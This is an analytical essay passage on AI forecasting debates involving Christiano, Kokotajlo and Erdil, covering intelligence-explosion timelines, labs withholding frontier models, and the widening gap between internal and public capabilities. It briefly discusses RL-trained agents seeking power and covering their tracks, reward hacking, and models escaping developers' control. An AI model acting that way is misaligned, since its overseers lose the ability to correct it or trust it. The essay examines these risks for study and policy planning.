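Christiano told Patel, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that the transition was very unlikely to look smooth. But he had just said that people would probably need to slow the process down, so he seems to have meant an orderly transition rather than progress without sudden jumps. Mowshowitz thinks the world Christiano describes is, apart from the timing, close to the one he might have described in 2016.

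The forecast fits less well with Christiano's 2018 claim that slightly weaker AI would already have transformed the economy. In September he wrote that six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the transformer. That would be about 18 times the average pace of those years. Each weaker version along the way would have only weeks to affect anything outside the lab. He is very unsure when full automation will come, and thinks it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.

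Christiano's account of training in an intelligence explosion has little in common with iterated distillation and amplification. According to Patel, he thinks a system could train entirely inside a data centre and still leave people very little chance of competing with or controlling it. Skill in simulated tasks may not carry over to the real world, but Christiano expects a superintelligence to be good at learning from real experience, so it wouldn't need to have practised everything beforehand.

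Christiano says labs now train agents by reinforcement learning to get as much reward as they can, and he fears this could motivate the agents to seek power and cover their tracks. His own scheme was meant to avoid this kind of training. He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is that AIs will solve the problem during the intelligence explosion. This resembles his scheme only in that AIs help to supervise stronger AIs, and nobody would have established first that the helpers are trustworthy.

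### Smooth inside the lab, sudden outside

Christiano's argument that there would be warning assumes that people can see the progress as it happens. In the same earlier discussion, he said that technologies seem to appear suddenly mostly when a large private project works for a while without telling anyone. To outsiders, the result looks like a jump, as AlphaGo Zero's did. He thought this was becoming rarer.

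AI companies may be withholding their strongest models more often. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, and released a model of the same class for general use in June. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. Later that month, Axios reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be safely released. Some staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. These are employees' accounts, and they don't show how large the gap between internal and public models is.

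A fixed delay doesn't create a jump. If a lab releases every model exactly six months late, the public curve has the same shape as the internal one, shifted by six months. But the gap in ability grows as progress gets faster:

gap = rate of progress × delay

When Anthropic's models gained 15 points a year on AECI, a six-month delay left the public 7.5 points behind. At 29 points a year, the same delay leaves the public 14.5 points behind, or about a year of progress at the old rate. If research ran 18 times as fast as before, the same delay would leave the public behind by nine years of progress at the old rate.

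Public progress jumps when the delay between finishing a model and releasing it changes. If a lab that normally releases models as soon as they are ready holds everything back for a year, progress seems to stop, and sceptics may conclude that the technology has reached its limits. The next release then delivers the whole year's progress at once. A lab may have good safety reasons for the delay, but publishing test results for the models it holds back would still give the public most of the warning that regular releases provide.

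The public could also feel the effects of a model that no lab ever releases, because the model could do research, escape its developers' control or be stolen. Constantin reports that Christiano said unsophisticated intruders had recently got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and could have extracted most of the companies' algorithmic work. He thinks fixing the security would take months, perhaps six to 12. A rival that stole the methods would gain several years of progress at once, even if the original lab had made it gradually.

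Secrecy also makes it harder to forecast how steep the curve will become. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss why AI companies hold the data that would settle the main questions, and they consider the case for making it public. For example, a lab could publish data on how well its small experiments predict which ideas work at large scale.

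### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed these questions with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in late November. Erdil thinks he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about what he calls a software-only singularity, in which the research loop runs on a fixed amount of compute and a roughly fixed amount of data from outside the models. In that scenario, efficiency would improve by many orders of magnitude before the process fizzled out, and the world might get ten years of progress in six months.

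Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance in the next three years because he doesn't think the evidence supports more. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Today's models need far more data than people do to learn a skill, but he expects weaknesses like this to disappear fairly quickly once research speeds up.

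The two steps in Kokotajlo's argument, automation and then explosion, need different evidence. Suppose he and Erdil both gave automation an 80% chance within three years. Kokotajlo would then have to put the chance of an explosion after automation at 63% or more, and Erdil would have to put it between 13% and 25%. METR's findings about Anthropic made Davidson expect automation sooner but left him unsure about an explosion, the step Erdil doubts most.

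The discussion also covered whether AI research results can be checked. If they can, labs can train models to do research much as they trained them to do mathematics. But if checking a result requires a large and expensive training run, this training will be slow, and automation may come later than Kokotajlo expects.

They also disagree about how future AIs that far outnumber humans would treat us, and about how much we can learn from current models mostly seeming nice. But Patel had expected more of a debate. Both men think that even a 20% chance requires a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence may require a global treaty.

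Their predictions for 2027 are further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AIs that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Both abilities would be impressive, but they are compatible with his median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

If 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, that would be only modest evidence against Kokotajlo. If he gave an explosion that year a 50% chance and Erdil gave it 5%, someone who had found the two equally credible should favour Erdil by about two to one after a year without one. An explosion would be stronger evidence, and they should then favour Kokotajlo by ten to one.

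Other forecasters have moved towards Kokotajlo's view since METR's report. Patel said that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, and he now expects it by 2030. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, has also shortened its forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance that an AI can take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default. He points out that past measurements are noisy, and that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when things happen. He therefore wants plans that would work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or much later.
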